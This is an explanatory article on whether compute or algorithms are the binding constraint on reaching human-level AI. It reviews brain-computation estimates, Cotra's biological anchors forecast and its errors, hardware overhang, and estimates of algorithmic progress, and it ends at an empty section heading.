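# Whether hardware or software now limits progress towards human-level AI, and how forecasters have judged it

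## What it means for hardware or software to limit AI progress

Human-level artificial intelligence is hypothetical AI that could do the work people do, across most or all tasks, about as well as they do it. Building it takes computing hardware and software that makes good use of that hardware. Researchers disagree about which of the two is now in shorter supply. Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive depend heavily on the answer, because outsiders can measure how fast hardware grows, while any missing software may depend on ideas that nobody has had yet. Some of the disagreement is about evidence, but a good deal of it arises because people use the same words for different questions.

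### Compute, algorithms and data

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers give the network examples instead of writing its rules by hand, and a training procedure adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. The amount of calculation this takes is called compute, and it is measured in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps statistics on AI, estimates that training xAI's language model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which puts it among the largest training runs with a public estimate. Companies also use compute to run finished models for users and to run experiments that test whether research ideas work.

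Software is everything other than hardware. It includes the training data as well as the algorithms, a term that covers the network's architecture and the methods developers use to train and run it.

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, developers run tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months while the model learns patterns from billions or trillions of examples (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). In post-training, they refine the model, for instance by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Much of the recent improvement has come from post-training and from letting models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which uses more compute per answer. Software can also substitute for hardware. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5,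 yet GPT-5 does better on a range of tests.

### Three questions that sound like one

The ideal-software question is whether hardware that exists today could run a human-level AI, given ideal software. *Human-level hardware timeline* (AI Impacts, 2017) made this precise by defining hardware as human-level when it can perform as many computations as a human brain at no greater cost, and software as human-level when it uses hardware as efficiently as the brain does. Either can make up for a shortfall in the other, so an AI might match a person by running inefficient software on very powerful machines or highly efficient software on modest ones.

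There is a hardware overhang if existing hardware could affordably run human-level AI but nobody has the software yet. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* explains that this matters to forecasters because the machines to run many copies will already exist when somebody develops the software, so many powerful systems will probably be running very soon after the first. This concerns the cost of running a finished system, not the cost of finding or training one.

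The scaling question is whether more compute, used with today's methods, would be enough to reach human-level AI. The answer could be yes, but at a ruinous cost. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that today's methods would need a million times the compute of the largest current training run. Reaching that level would take between eight and nine years if compute grew fivefold a year, and about twenty if it only doubled each year. The answer could also be no, however much is spent, if today's methods lack something that more compute can't supply. A common candidate is the ability to keep learning after training.

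The marginal question is which input would speed progress most if it were increased now while the others stayed fixed. That input is the binding constraint, and "bottleneck" should refer to it.

A person can consistently answer "yes" to the ideal-software question and "compute" to the marginal one. For example, a researcher might think that a single large data centre could run thousands of human-level AIs if somebody knew how to build them. Finding that software would still take compute, because people in this field mostly find out whether an idea works by training models with it. Some of those trials have to be big, since an idea that helps a small model may do little for a large one. If her colleagues have ten ideas for every one they have the compute to test, she would gain more from buying chips than from hiring more colleagues, who would add to the ideas waiting to be tested.

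Conversely, someone can believe that no existing machine could run a human-level AI and still, without contradiction, prefer more researchers to more chips. They may expect better algorithms to reduce the computing power needed faster than factories can increase the supply.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports what the company's researchers said they would trade to keep their AI coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. Together, the answers suggest that losing 30% of the compute would hurt about as much as losing 40% of the people, which makes compute slightly scarcer. The evidence is thin, because these are stated preferences over one quarter at one company, but it does bear on the marginal value of compute and staff, unlike many better-known statistics.

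### Effective compute

To compare hardware and software on one scale, researchers usually convert software into compute. An essay in the Gradient Updates newsletter of Epoch AI explains how. Plot the capability of models against the compute that went into training them, and the result is a rising line. A better algorithm or cleaner data moves the line to the left, since the same capability now takes less compute. The factor by which it moves is the efficiency gain, A. Multiplying it by the training compute, C, gives effective compute, E:

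E = A × C

A equals 1 in whatever base year one chooses. If software has become ten times as efficient since then, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP today counts as 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute, because the old software would have needed that much to get the same result.

If compute grows fivefold in a year and software efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 5 × 3 = 15-fold. Logarithms can divide the credit between the two because they turn the product into a sum: log 15 = log 5 + log 3, or about 1.18 = 0.70 + 0.48. Software contributes 0.48 of the 1.18, about 41%, and compute contributes the other 59%. On this scale, doubling compute counts the same as doubling software efficiency.

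The formula treats A and C as independent, but they may not be, because some innovations help more when more compute is available. The newsletter's main example is the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, whose advantage over an older design widens as training runs grow. Suppose that A is proportional to C to the power 0.3. A fivefold increase in compute then raises A by a factor of 1.6 without any new innovation, and a statistician looking back at the year would attribute to software a gain that came from more compute.

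The formula also fails for any capability that the old software could not have reached with any amount of compute, because no finite A describes such an improvement. Bengio and colleagues allow for such cases when they write that algorithmic advances can bring qualitatively new capabilities as well as savings.

### How fast the inputs are growing

The numbers in the example are close to the real ones. Bengio and colleagues estimate that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about 5× a year, algorithmic efficiency roughly 2–6× a year, and training datasets 2.5× a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, also gives 5× a year for frontier language models since 2020, and the institute elsewhere gives a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. Compute growth is therefore better measured than efficiency growth. If compute grows 5× a year, the software share is 30% if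 efficiency doubles each year and 53% if it grows sixfold, so it is unclear which share is larger.

Most of the growth in compute comes from higher spending. Epoch AI finds that AI chips' performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, while the cost of training a frontier model has grown 3.5× a year. Together, these imply that compute grows about 5.2× a year, close to the observed total, with spending accounting for roughly three-quarters of the growth on a log scale. This is a rough calculation because the two trends may not cover the same years, but the imbalance is large.

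The trend may be hard to sustain. Companies have been training for longer as well as on more chips, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the scaling since 2018 to longer runs. It expects that source of growth to run out around 2027, because runs of more than about nine months stop making economic sense. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing at only 2.5× a year, and the largest training runs cannot grow faster than the supply of chips indefinitely. "Hardware limits progress" might therefore mean that the limit is chip design, factory output or how much money investors will put up, and these could ease or tighten separately.

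### Why a share does not identify the bottleneck

A 41% share for software reflects how much software and hardware each grew over some past period, so it doesn't show that hardware matters more. Which one limits progress depends on how much further progress a little more of each would bring.

The software share of progress does not show whether hardware or software is the limit. Suppose two companies each increase their compute fivefold and their software efficiency threefold in a year, which gives both a software share of 41%. At the first, researchers have a long list of promising ideas but wait weeks for chips to test them on, so extra compute would speed up progress. At the second, chips stand idle because the staff have run out of things worth trying, so progress would speed up with extra researchers.

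The formula cannot distinguish them because C covers only the compute used to train the model. It omits experiment compute and researchers' time, which make A grow. Economists have tried to model how far one of these can replace the other, but this is hard to determine. An input may even have a large share because it was easy to get. If companies could raise compute fivefold every year by spending more, while good ideas came slowly however much they spent, compute would have by far the larger share even though ideas were the bottleneck.

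### What counts as human-level

The size of the remaining gap depends on the target, and forecasters use several. The best-known survey of AI researchers asks about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines this as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The definition includes physical work, such as wiring a house, and requires machines to cost less than workers. It concerns feasibility, not adoption, so HLMI could exist even if most employers did not use it.

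Grace and colleagues asked other respondents about "full automation of labor", the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116, though one would expect similar dates. Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates differ, but suggest that people may have read the second question as being about adoption despite the instructions, or that thinking through particular jobs first made them more cautious. The change of wording moved the forecast by almost seventy years, more than most disagreements about hardware and software could.

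Other definitions of human-level AI, both older and newer, often set an easier target. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent out a questionnaire in 2012 and 2013, reproduced in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), that also used the term HLMI, but required only that a machine could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks, which leaves out physical work such as plumbing and surgery. AI could reach a cognitive target years before one that includes physical work. In the fastest of the scenarios for 2030 that Bengio and colleagues present, AI matches human remote workers at cognitive tasks but still largely lags at physical ones.

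These choices affect which input looks scarce. With a cost limit, meeting the definition depends partly on the price of hardware. A machine that could do a surgeon's whole job at ten times a surgeon's salary would not meet the survey's definition of HLMI, but cheaper chips alone might be enough to change that. Including physical tasks makes hardware look less like the constraint if the main thing missing is training data for robots.

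Time horizons measure AI progress without requiring agreement on what counts as human-level AI. The idea comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025) proposed rating a model by the length of task it can complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how this is measured. METR hires skilled professionals to do most of the tasks, which largely come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks, fits a curve for the agent's chance of success against the human time, and finds the point where the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore means that the agent has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes skilled professionals two hours, though the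 agent itself usually finishes much faster.

METR (2026) estimates the long-run trend at one doubling every six or seven months. The trend has become harder to measure as models improve, and in May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. That November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were still improving quickly at the skills that matter for AI research, and that those skills were getting harder to measure.

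Individual estimates are much less certain than the trend. For Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under 2 hours to over 20. Horizons also depend heavily on the kind of work. They were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight, and a model from the same family managed only about two minutes' worth of making coffee in the real world. No particular number of hours amounts to human-level AI either. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, while most months-long human projects involve other people, and there is a reasonable argument that a true AGI would have no finite horizon.

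## Estimates based on the human brain

The human brain is the only known example of human-level intelligence, so forecasters since the 1970s have used it as a rough guide to how much computing such intelligence takes. They estimate how many operations the brain performs each second, then extend the trend in computer prices to predict the year in which a machine of that power will become affordable. Using that year as a forecast for human-level AI assumes that the software will be ready at about the same time.

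### From the retina to the whole brain

In the early 1970s Hans Moravec, later a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, was writing computer vision programs and found his laboratory's mainframe far too slow to interpret images in real time. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that this conclusion contradicted the prevailing view. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, held that existing computers, which ran about a million instructions per second, were already fast enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins".

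Moravec's best-known estimate starts from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Researchers know fairly well what the retina does, and they had written robot-vision programs that do something similar. As Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, describes it, the retina reports edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each of these detections, so matching the retina takes

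10⁶ points × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions per second.

The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, which brings the total to 10¹⁴.

The scaling step is the weakest because it assumes the rest of the brain does as much useful computing per cubic centimetre as the retina. In the 1980s Moravec had scaled by the number of neurons instead and got 10¹³. He switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina, and this raised his estimate tenfold. He used chess as a check. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, performed the equivalent of about 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, a thirtieth of the brain estimate, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. He gave no independent reason for that fraction, so the agreement is weak evidence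 for his estimate.

Moravec's predicted dates also changed. In 1974 he estimated the brain's computing power at 10¹² operations per second and thought an Apollo-scale effort could assemble that much in about ten years. His essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978) suggested human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade". By the mid-1980s he expected a $10,000 computer to reach 10¹³ operations per second by 2020 or 2030, and in 1998 he expected cheap machines to reach 10¹⁴ in the 2020s.

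The later hardware forecasts were good. In 2020, a chip capable of about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second cost around $10,000, ten times Moravec's target price, with most of the decade he had forecast for still remaining. Predictions of AI based on hardware were much less accurate. According to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* projected strong AI for about 2010, when supercomputers would perform 10¹³ operations per second. Virginia Tech passed that speed in 2004 with 1,100 linked Macintosh computers costing about $6 million, but human-level AI did not follow.

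Moravec argued that AI had to wait for cheap machines, because nobody would spend a supercomputer on imitating one person when physicists needed it. He thought this also explained the field's slow start. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became about 100,000 times more powerful, but AI researchers moved to cheaper machines instead of faster ones, and a typical AI program still had about a million instructions per second to work with. After 1990 the computing power available to AI programs doubled every year, and they began to recognise speech and steer cars. Later history fits this account. Epoch AI points out that many of the methods behind modern AI are decades old and became competitive only once researchers had more compute. But programmers were also learning during the 1990s, so the timing doesn't show how much programs would have improved without faster machines.

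### Counting signals in the brain

Most other estimates count the electrical pulses, or spikes, that neurons send to one another across junctions called synapses. They multiply the number of synapses in the brain by the average rate at which spikes arrive at each one, and by an assumed number of operations for each arrival. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used this method in 1999, with 10¹⁴ connections at 200 calculations a second each, for a total of 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second.

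Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* added estimates based on working models of parts of the brain. A simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, a region involved in movement, needed about 10⁸ calculations per second. That is 10⁴ per neuron, or 10¹⁵ for a whole brain of 10¹¹ neurons. A model of how the brain locates sounds gave a whole-brain estimate of 10¹⁴. Kurzweil estimated that reproducing a particular person's personality would take 10¹⁹, allowing a thousand calculations for every spike through a synapse. He expected machines to pass for human in typed conversation by 2029, and much of the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain.

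The most thorough treatment is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020). Carlsmith, a philosopher, consulted more than 30 experts for the report, which he wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He gives most weight to the "mechanistic" method, which estimates how much computing it would take to model the brain's workings in enough detail to reproduce what it can do. If 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes pass through synapses each second, and each requires 1 to 100 FLOP, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Another method, which Moravec used, scales up from a part of the brain that machines can already imitate. It gives broadly compatible answers, but Carlsmith trusts them less because the retina and the visual cortex may not be typical of the brain as a whole.

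Physics limits how much computation the brain can do. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, and the brain runs on about 20 watts. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, calculated from this that the brain can't erase more than about 2 × 10²² bits a second. Carlsmith also mentions an AI Impacts estimate of between 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, based on how fast the brain moves information, though he did not vet it.

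Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to do what the brain does, and that there is less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10²¹. He is estimating how much computation would suffice, which may be more than the minimum. He compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge before building a new one. If the old bridge took 100,000 bricks, that many is enough, but a better engineer might need far fewer.

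At 2020 prices, ten of the $10,000 chips mentioned above would have provided 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for about $100,000. Reaching the top of the mechanistic range, 10¹⁷, would have required a thousand chips costing $10 million, which many companies could have afforded. These calculations leave out memory and the speed at which data moves between chips, which Carlsmith notes are often the real limit.

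### How much of the biology matters

All of these figures depend on which events in the brain one counts as computation. Researchers usually count spikes arriving at synapses. But neurons also release chemicals that diffuse widely, the branches on which they receive signals may do some processing of their own, and the surrounding glial cells may do more than maintenance. Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that imitating a brain would take 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at a coarse level of detail and 10⁴³ if one had to track single molecules. In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, attendees put the requirement between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵, well above Carlsmith's range. The attendees were not a random sample of neuroscientists, and copying a particular brain is harder than matching its abilities.

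Neuroscience can't yet settle the matter. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but nobody has built a simulation that behaves like the worm across a wide range of conditions. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor. They could observe and alter any part of it, but still couldn't produce a meaningful account of how it processes information. Since these methods failed on a simple chip, they may well miss something important in the brain.

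According to Carlsmith, experts often disagree about where the burden of proof lies. Some start with simple models that have had some success and ask for evidence that more detail is needed. Others start with the full complexity of the cell and want proof before leaving anything out. Carlsmith finds the case for lower estimates stronger, and a fair argument for his view is that an AI has to reproduce the brain's abilities, not its chemistry. But he admits that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low estimates.

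### A lifetime of learning

Training a system can take far more computation than running it. Carlsmith's example is an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a picture but took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times as much.

The brain suggests a figure for training too. Suppose that it performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and takes 30 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, to become a competent adult. The computation in its upbringing is then

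10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP.

AI developers had passed the estimated compute of a human upbringing, about 10²⁴ FLOP, by 2022. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP in 2020, and Epoch AI puts Google's language model PaLM, from 2022, at about 2.5 × 10²⁴. PaLM was capable for its time, but it could not do the office job of a 30-year-old. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 500 times the estimate for a human upbringing.

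One explanation is that current training methods get less out of each operation than the brain does. If the estimate of 10¹⁵ is right, they were less efficient by a factor of at least 2.5 for PaLM, and at least 500 for any model that used as much compute as Grok 4 and still fell short of human level. This explanation is plausible because people learn from far less data than language models do. But inefficiency doesn't account for all of the difference, since a language model also uses part of its compute to learn more facts and languages than any person could.

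The other explanation is that the calculation is a poor guide. The brain may do more than 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it does 10¹⁷, a lifetime comes to 10²⁶ FLOP, and Grok 4's training used only five times that. If it does 10²¹, a lifetime comes to 10³⁰ FLOP, which no known training run has approached. The calculation also treats a newborn's brain as a blank network, although evolution shaped its structure and ways of learning over hundreds of millions of years.

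Either way, the result rules out the simplest version of the hardware argument, in which AI reaches human level once training compute matches the brain's. More compute could still help, because a learning method a thousand times less efficient than the brain's could reach human level with a thousand times the compute.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then also at Open Philanthropy, built a forecast around this uncertainty in her 2020 draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. TAI stands for transformative AI, which she defined as AI with an impact on the world at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's. She asked when a developer could first afford the compute to train a single model that, run in many copies, would have that effect.

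She first estimated how much compute the training would take using 2020 methods. There is no obvious way to know this, so she used six hypotheses, or anchors, each based on a different comparison with biology. She gave them a combined weight of 90% and kept the other 10% for the possibility that all six were much too low. The table gives Epoch AI's summary of the anchors.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
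|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network with the brain's processing power that needs 1 to 1,000 seconds of experience per lesson | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | The brain's processing power, with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | As for the short horizon, but 1,000 to 1 million seconds per lesson | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
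| Neural network, long horizon | As for the short horizon, but 1 million to 1 billion seconds per lesson | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra gave most of the weight to the neural network anchors. These multiply the compute a brain-sized model uses per second of experience by the number of lessons it needs and the length of each lesson. She called the length of a lesson the effective horizon length, meaning the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. Predicting the next word gives feedback almost at once, but when learning to run a company, it might take months to find out whether a decision was good. Her range for the horizon length was one second to a billion seconds (about 32 years), and she called this length the largest uncertainty in the report.

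The lifetime anchor is ten thousand times higher than the simple calculation above. Cotra raised it partly because engineered systems tend to be less efficient than natural ones. A low figure would also have implied a substantial chance that systems such as AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, already used enough compute to be transformative, and they clearly weren't transformative.

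Cotra then estimated when developers could afford the required compute, assuming that its price would halve about every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Better software would halve the compute required every two to three years, with a limit on the total reduction that depended on the anchor.

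Combining the two halves gave a probability of about 8% that transformative AI would be affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She thought the model overstated the near-term chances because it ignored obstacles such as regulation. She also thought it understated the long-term ones, because by then researchers would probably have found approaches other than scaling up the methods of 2020.

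In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040, partly because she had lowered the bar to AI that automated most AI research, which she thought would soon lead to the rest. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says that the software engineering forecasts she had made that January already looked much too conservative by March. She also gave a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2026, meaning that firing all human technical staff would slow progress by only 25%. This milestone differs from the one in her report, so the forecast doesn't translate into a new median, but it is hard to reconcile with a median of 2050.

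### Where the forecast went wrong

Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, argues that the structure of Cotra's model held up well and that most of its error came from one input, the rate of software progress. Cotra came close on spending and on the price of compute. Her software estimate relied mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model because she expected researchers to improve faster on a narrow test than on the broad abilities such a model would need. Her assumption comes to roughly 1.3× a year, while later estimates for advanced models were nearer 3×.

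This and an error about the length of training runs meant that effective compute grew about 10.7× a year, not the 3.6× the model implied. If transformative AI needs a trillion times the effective compute of GPT-3, which is close to the medium-horizon anchor, reaching it takes about 22 years at 3.6× a year but less than 12 at 10.7×.

Cotra's forecast, the best-known one based on hardware, probably gave too late a date because it underestimated software progress, which she had said was the part she had researched least. The choice of anchor seems to have mattered less than critics expected. Alexander reports that the forecast barely changes if one keeps only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, because the extreme anchors roughly cancel out.

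Only the forecast's inputs can be checked so far. If transformative AI needs as much compute as the long-horizon anchor implies, it could still arrive in the 2040s even with faster software progress. The field has already passed the lifetime anchor, which requires the least compute. If software efficiency doubled each year between 2020 and 2025, the low end of the range that Bengio and colleagues give, Grok 4's training run was equivalent to about 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP using 2020 methods, which is more than Cotra's median for that anchor. If efficiency tripled each year, the run was equivalent to about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and the short-horizon median is still about 800 times higher.

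### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, rejects the whole approach. In his analysis, the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how fast knowledge about building minds advances, and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of knowledge. One can plot the first on a graph, but the second is hard to measure, and we know almost nothing about the third. A good forecast of computing power is therefore not enough to predict the date, just as you can't work out when a car will arrive from its speed alone.

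He also thinks the brain's own figure is the wrong target, since a skilled designer could build an equally capable mind that uses fewer operations. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do in parallel much of what a fast chip could do in sequence with less computation. The brain's parts are also noisy, so it needs more of them to get a precise answer. Yudkowsky adds that the brain uses roughly half a million times more energy than physics requires for its computation. This last point is weaker than the others because it concerns the energy used per operation and doesn't show that the brain performs more operations than it needs.

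Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whom Carlsmith interviewed, gave a reason to doubt the efficiency argument. He expected that for at least some of the tasks people can do, the brain's methods are close to the best possible and use most of its resources. An AI that had to match people at everything would then need about as much computing power as the brain, however well it was designed. Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky can point to a demonstration, but Yudkowsky's case is easier to believe for arithmetic than for recognising a face in a crowd.

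Yudkowsky expected new ideas to overturn the calculation before 2050, either because existing methods would succeed early or because researchers would invent better ones. Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was right to expect an earlier date, but that no such upheaval has happened. Progress has mostly followed measurable trends in compute and efficiency, as Cotra expected. The most likely exception is the arrival around 2024 of models that use much more compute to reason before they answer. Alexander considers this a bend in the trend rather than a new paradigm, though someone who thinks changes in method determine the pace of progress could reasonably call it a new paradigm.

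### Evolution and the missing algorithm

The lifetime calculation leaves out the computation needed to find the brain's design, which the evolution anchor is an attempt to include. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ creatures with neurons were alive at any time, each computing on average about as much as a nematode worm. Critics find this absurd because the everyday nerve activity of worms is hardly a search for human intelligence. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023) reviewed such criticisms in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* and proposed an alternative estimate based on thermodynamics. The anchor makes more sense as a rough upper limit, because evolution found the brain by blind variation, and engineers who can measure which changes help should need far less computation.

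The size of the genome gives a better idea of what evolution passed on. Moravec observed that human DNA holds only a few billion bits, while the brain has about 100 trillion synapses, each storing perhaps a byte. The genome is therefore too small to specify each connection. It presumably encodes a general layout, some drives and a way of learning, and experience supplies the rest. If so, the software that AI lacks might be short. However, short programs can be very hard to find, and the genome doesn't include what children are taught by the people around them.

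Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies how brain-like AI might work, takes this argument furthest. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he argues that counting spikes and synapses overstates the computing power needed. In his view, much of what a neuron does is a roundabout way of performing a simple operation with slow, unreliable cells, and a chip can perform that operation directly. He thinks a single high-end gaming graphics card might be enough to run a human-level AI at human speed, once somebody knows the right algorithm.

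That would put the requirement at around 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the same as Moravec's figure. If such a system learned as a person does, 30 years of experience would take 10²³ FLOP, about what GPT-3 used in 2020. Hardware would then have been sufficient for years, and the problem would be almost entirely software. But the estimate is for an algorithm nobody has written. The brain shows that an efficient learning algorithm exists, but it provides little evidence of how long people will take to find it or how much compute their experiments will use.

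### Hardware overhang

If Byrnes or Carlsmith is roughly right, there is already a large hardware overhang, and only the software is missing. Grok 4's training gives a sense of the overhang's size. If we assume for illustration that the training lasted 100 days, the machines must have averaged about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. That is enough to run about 60,000 AIs at Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, about 600 at 10¹⁷, or less than one at 10²¹.

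Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg compared hardware-limited and software-limited arrivals in *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* (2010). If hardware is the limit, human-level AI arrives when the most powerful machines can only just run it. The first copies are few and expensive, and their number grows as computing gets cheaper. If software is the limit, the hardware overhang grows while researchers look for the answer, so more copies can run at the start. A long delay in software would therefore make the eventual change more abrupt, which is reason enough not to find slow progress reassuring.

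Modern training methods complicate the distinction between hardware and software limits, because a system can need much more computing power to train than to run. Under Cotra's medium-horizon anchor, training takes 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. To complete such a run in a year, a developer would need machines performing about 10²⁷ FLOP per second. If each copy of the finished model needed 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the same machines could then run a trillion copies. Hardware would have limited progress until training ended, yet AI would arrive with the abruptness that Shulman and Sandberg associated with a software limit.

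## Measuring software progress from released models

The date Cotra forecast was too late mainly because software improved faster than she had assumed. Most estimates of the rate of software progress come from released models. Researchers record how capable each model is and how much compute its training took. They then calculate how much of the improvement between models the extra compute explains, and attribute the rest, called the residual, to software. The size of the residual depends on how much capability a given increase in compute adds, which people were already arguing about in 2018.

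### The dispute over "AI and compute"

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. Doubling every two years, as in Moore's law for computer chips, would have produced a sevenfold increase. OpenAI took the trend as a reason to prepare for systems far more capable than those of the time.

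The trend came mostly from rising spending, which made it fragile. In *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018), Ryan Carey estimated that the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero cost perhaps $10 million. At that rate, the largest experiment would cost $200 billion, or 1% of American GDP, within five or six years. But Carey also calculated, using a middling estimate of the brain's computation, that three and a half more years of the trend would provide enough compute to simulate a human brain for 18 years.

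Ben Garfinkel drew a gloomier conclusion in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* (2018). He pointed out that people already knew roughly how far AI had come. If compute had grown much faster than they realised, each unit of it must have produced less progress than they thought, and they should expect progress to slow once the money ran out. In other fields, such as drug development, people usually see it as bad news when research spending grows fast but results stay steady.

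The trend broke almost immediately. A later note, *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, found that the compute used in the largest training run doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, when the trend implied about ten doublings. Language models still improved greatly in those years, partly because their training runs had started small and were catching up with the largest ones. A graph of compute could not settle the argument because it didn't show how much the added compute improved capability.

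### Two methods

The simpler method is to choose a level of performance and track the least compute anyone has needed to reach it. The image-recognition study that Cotra relied on used this method.

The estimated rate of progress depends on the capability level chosen. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in December 2025, applied the method to recent language models at many capability levels. The weighted average across levels was a 60-fold fall in required compute each year, while the median level gave a 16-fold fall.

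The alternative is to fit a statistical model that relates performance to compute and date across all the data. This avoids choosing a level, but *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) warns that the method needs a lot of data and assumes a particular mathematical relationship that is unlikely to be exactly right.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, produced the best-known estimate of this kind. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and looked at how well each predicted text from Wikipedia and a standard collection of news articles. Their equation for a model's prediction error, L, was in essence

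L = (A / N^α) × e^(−at) + (B / D^β) × e^(−bt)

Here N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training text and t is the time in years. The first term is the error from having too small a model, and the second is the error from having too little text. A and B are constants, and α and β describe how quickly the error falls as N and D grow. The two exponentials represent software progress, since they shrink the error each year even if N and D stay the same.

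A year of progress in the first term is equivalent to multiplying N by e^(a/α), and a year in the second to multiplying D by e^(b/β). Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so software progress multiplies effective compute by e^(a/α + b/β) a year. Ho and colleagues' data implied that the compute needed for a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Effective compute therefore grew about 2.7× a year, which people usually round to 3×.

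At this rate, efficiency would have improved 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023, while compute grew about a million-fold. On a log scale, compute accounts for 58% of the combined growth. But Ho and colleagues never observed an efficiency gain that large between any two models in their data.

They also divided the improvement in prediction itself among the factors behind it, averaging each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. By this measure, 60–95% of the gains came from larger models and datasets. The software share fell over time, from 41% between a 2012 network and a 2016 one to 7% between an early transformer of 2018 and GPT-3.

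### From predicting text to passing tests

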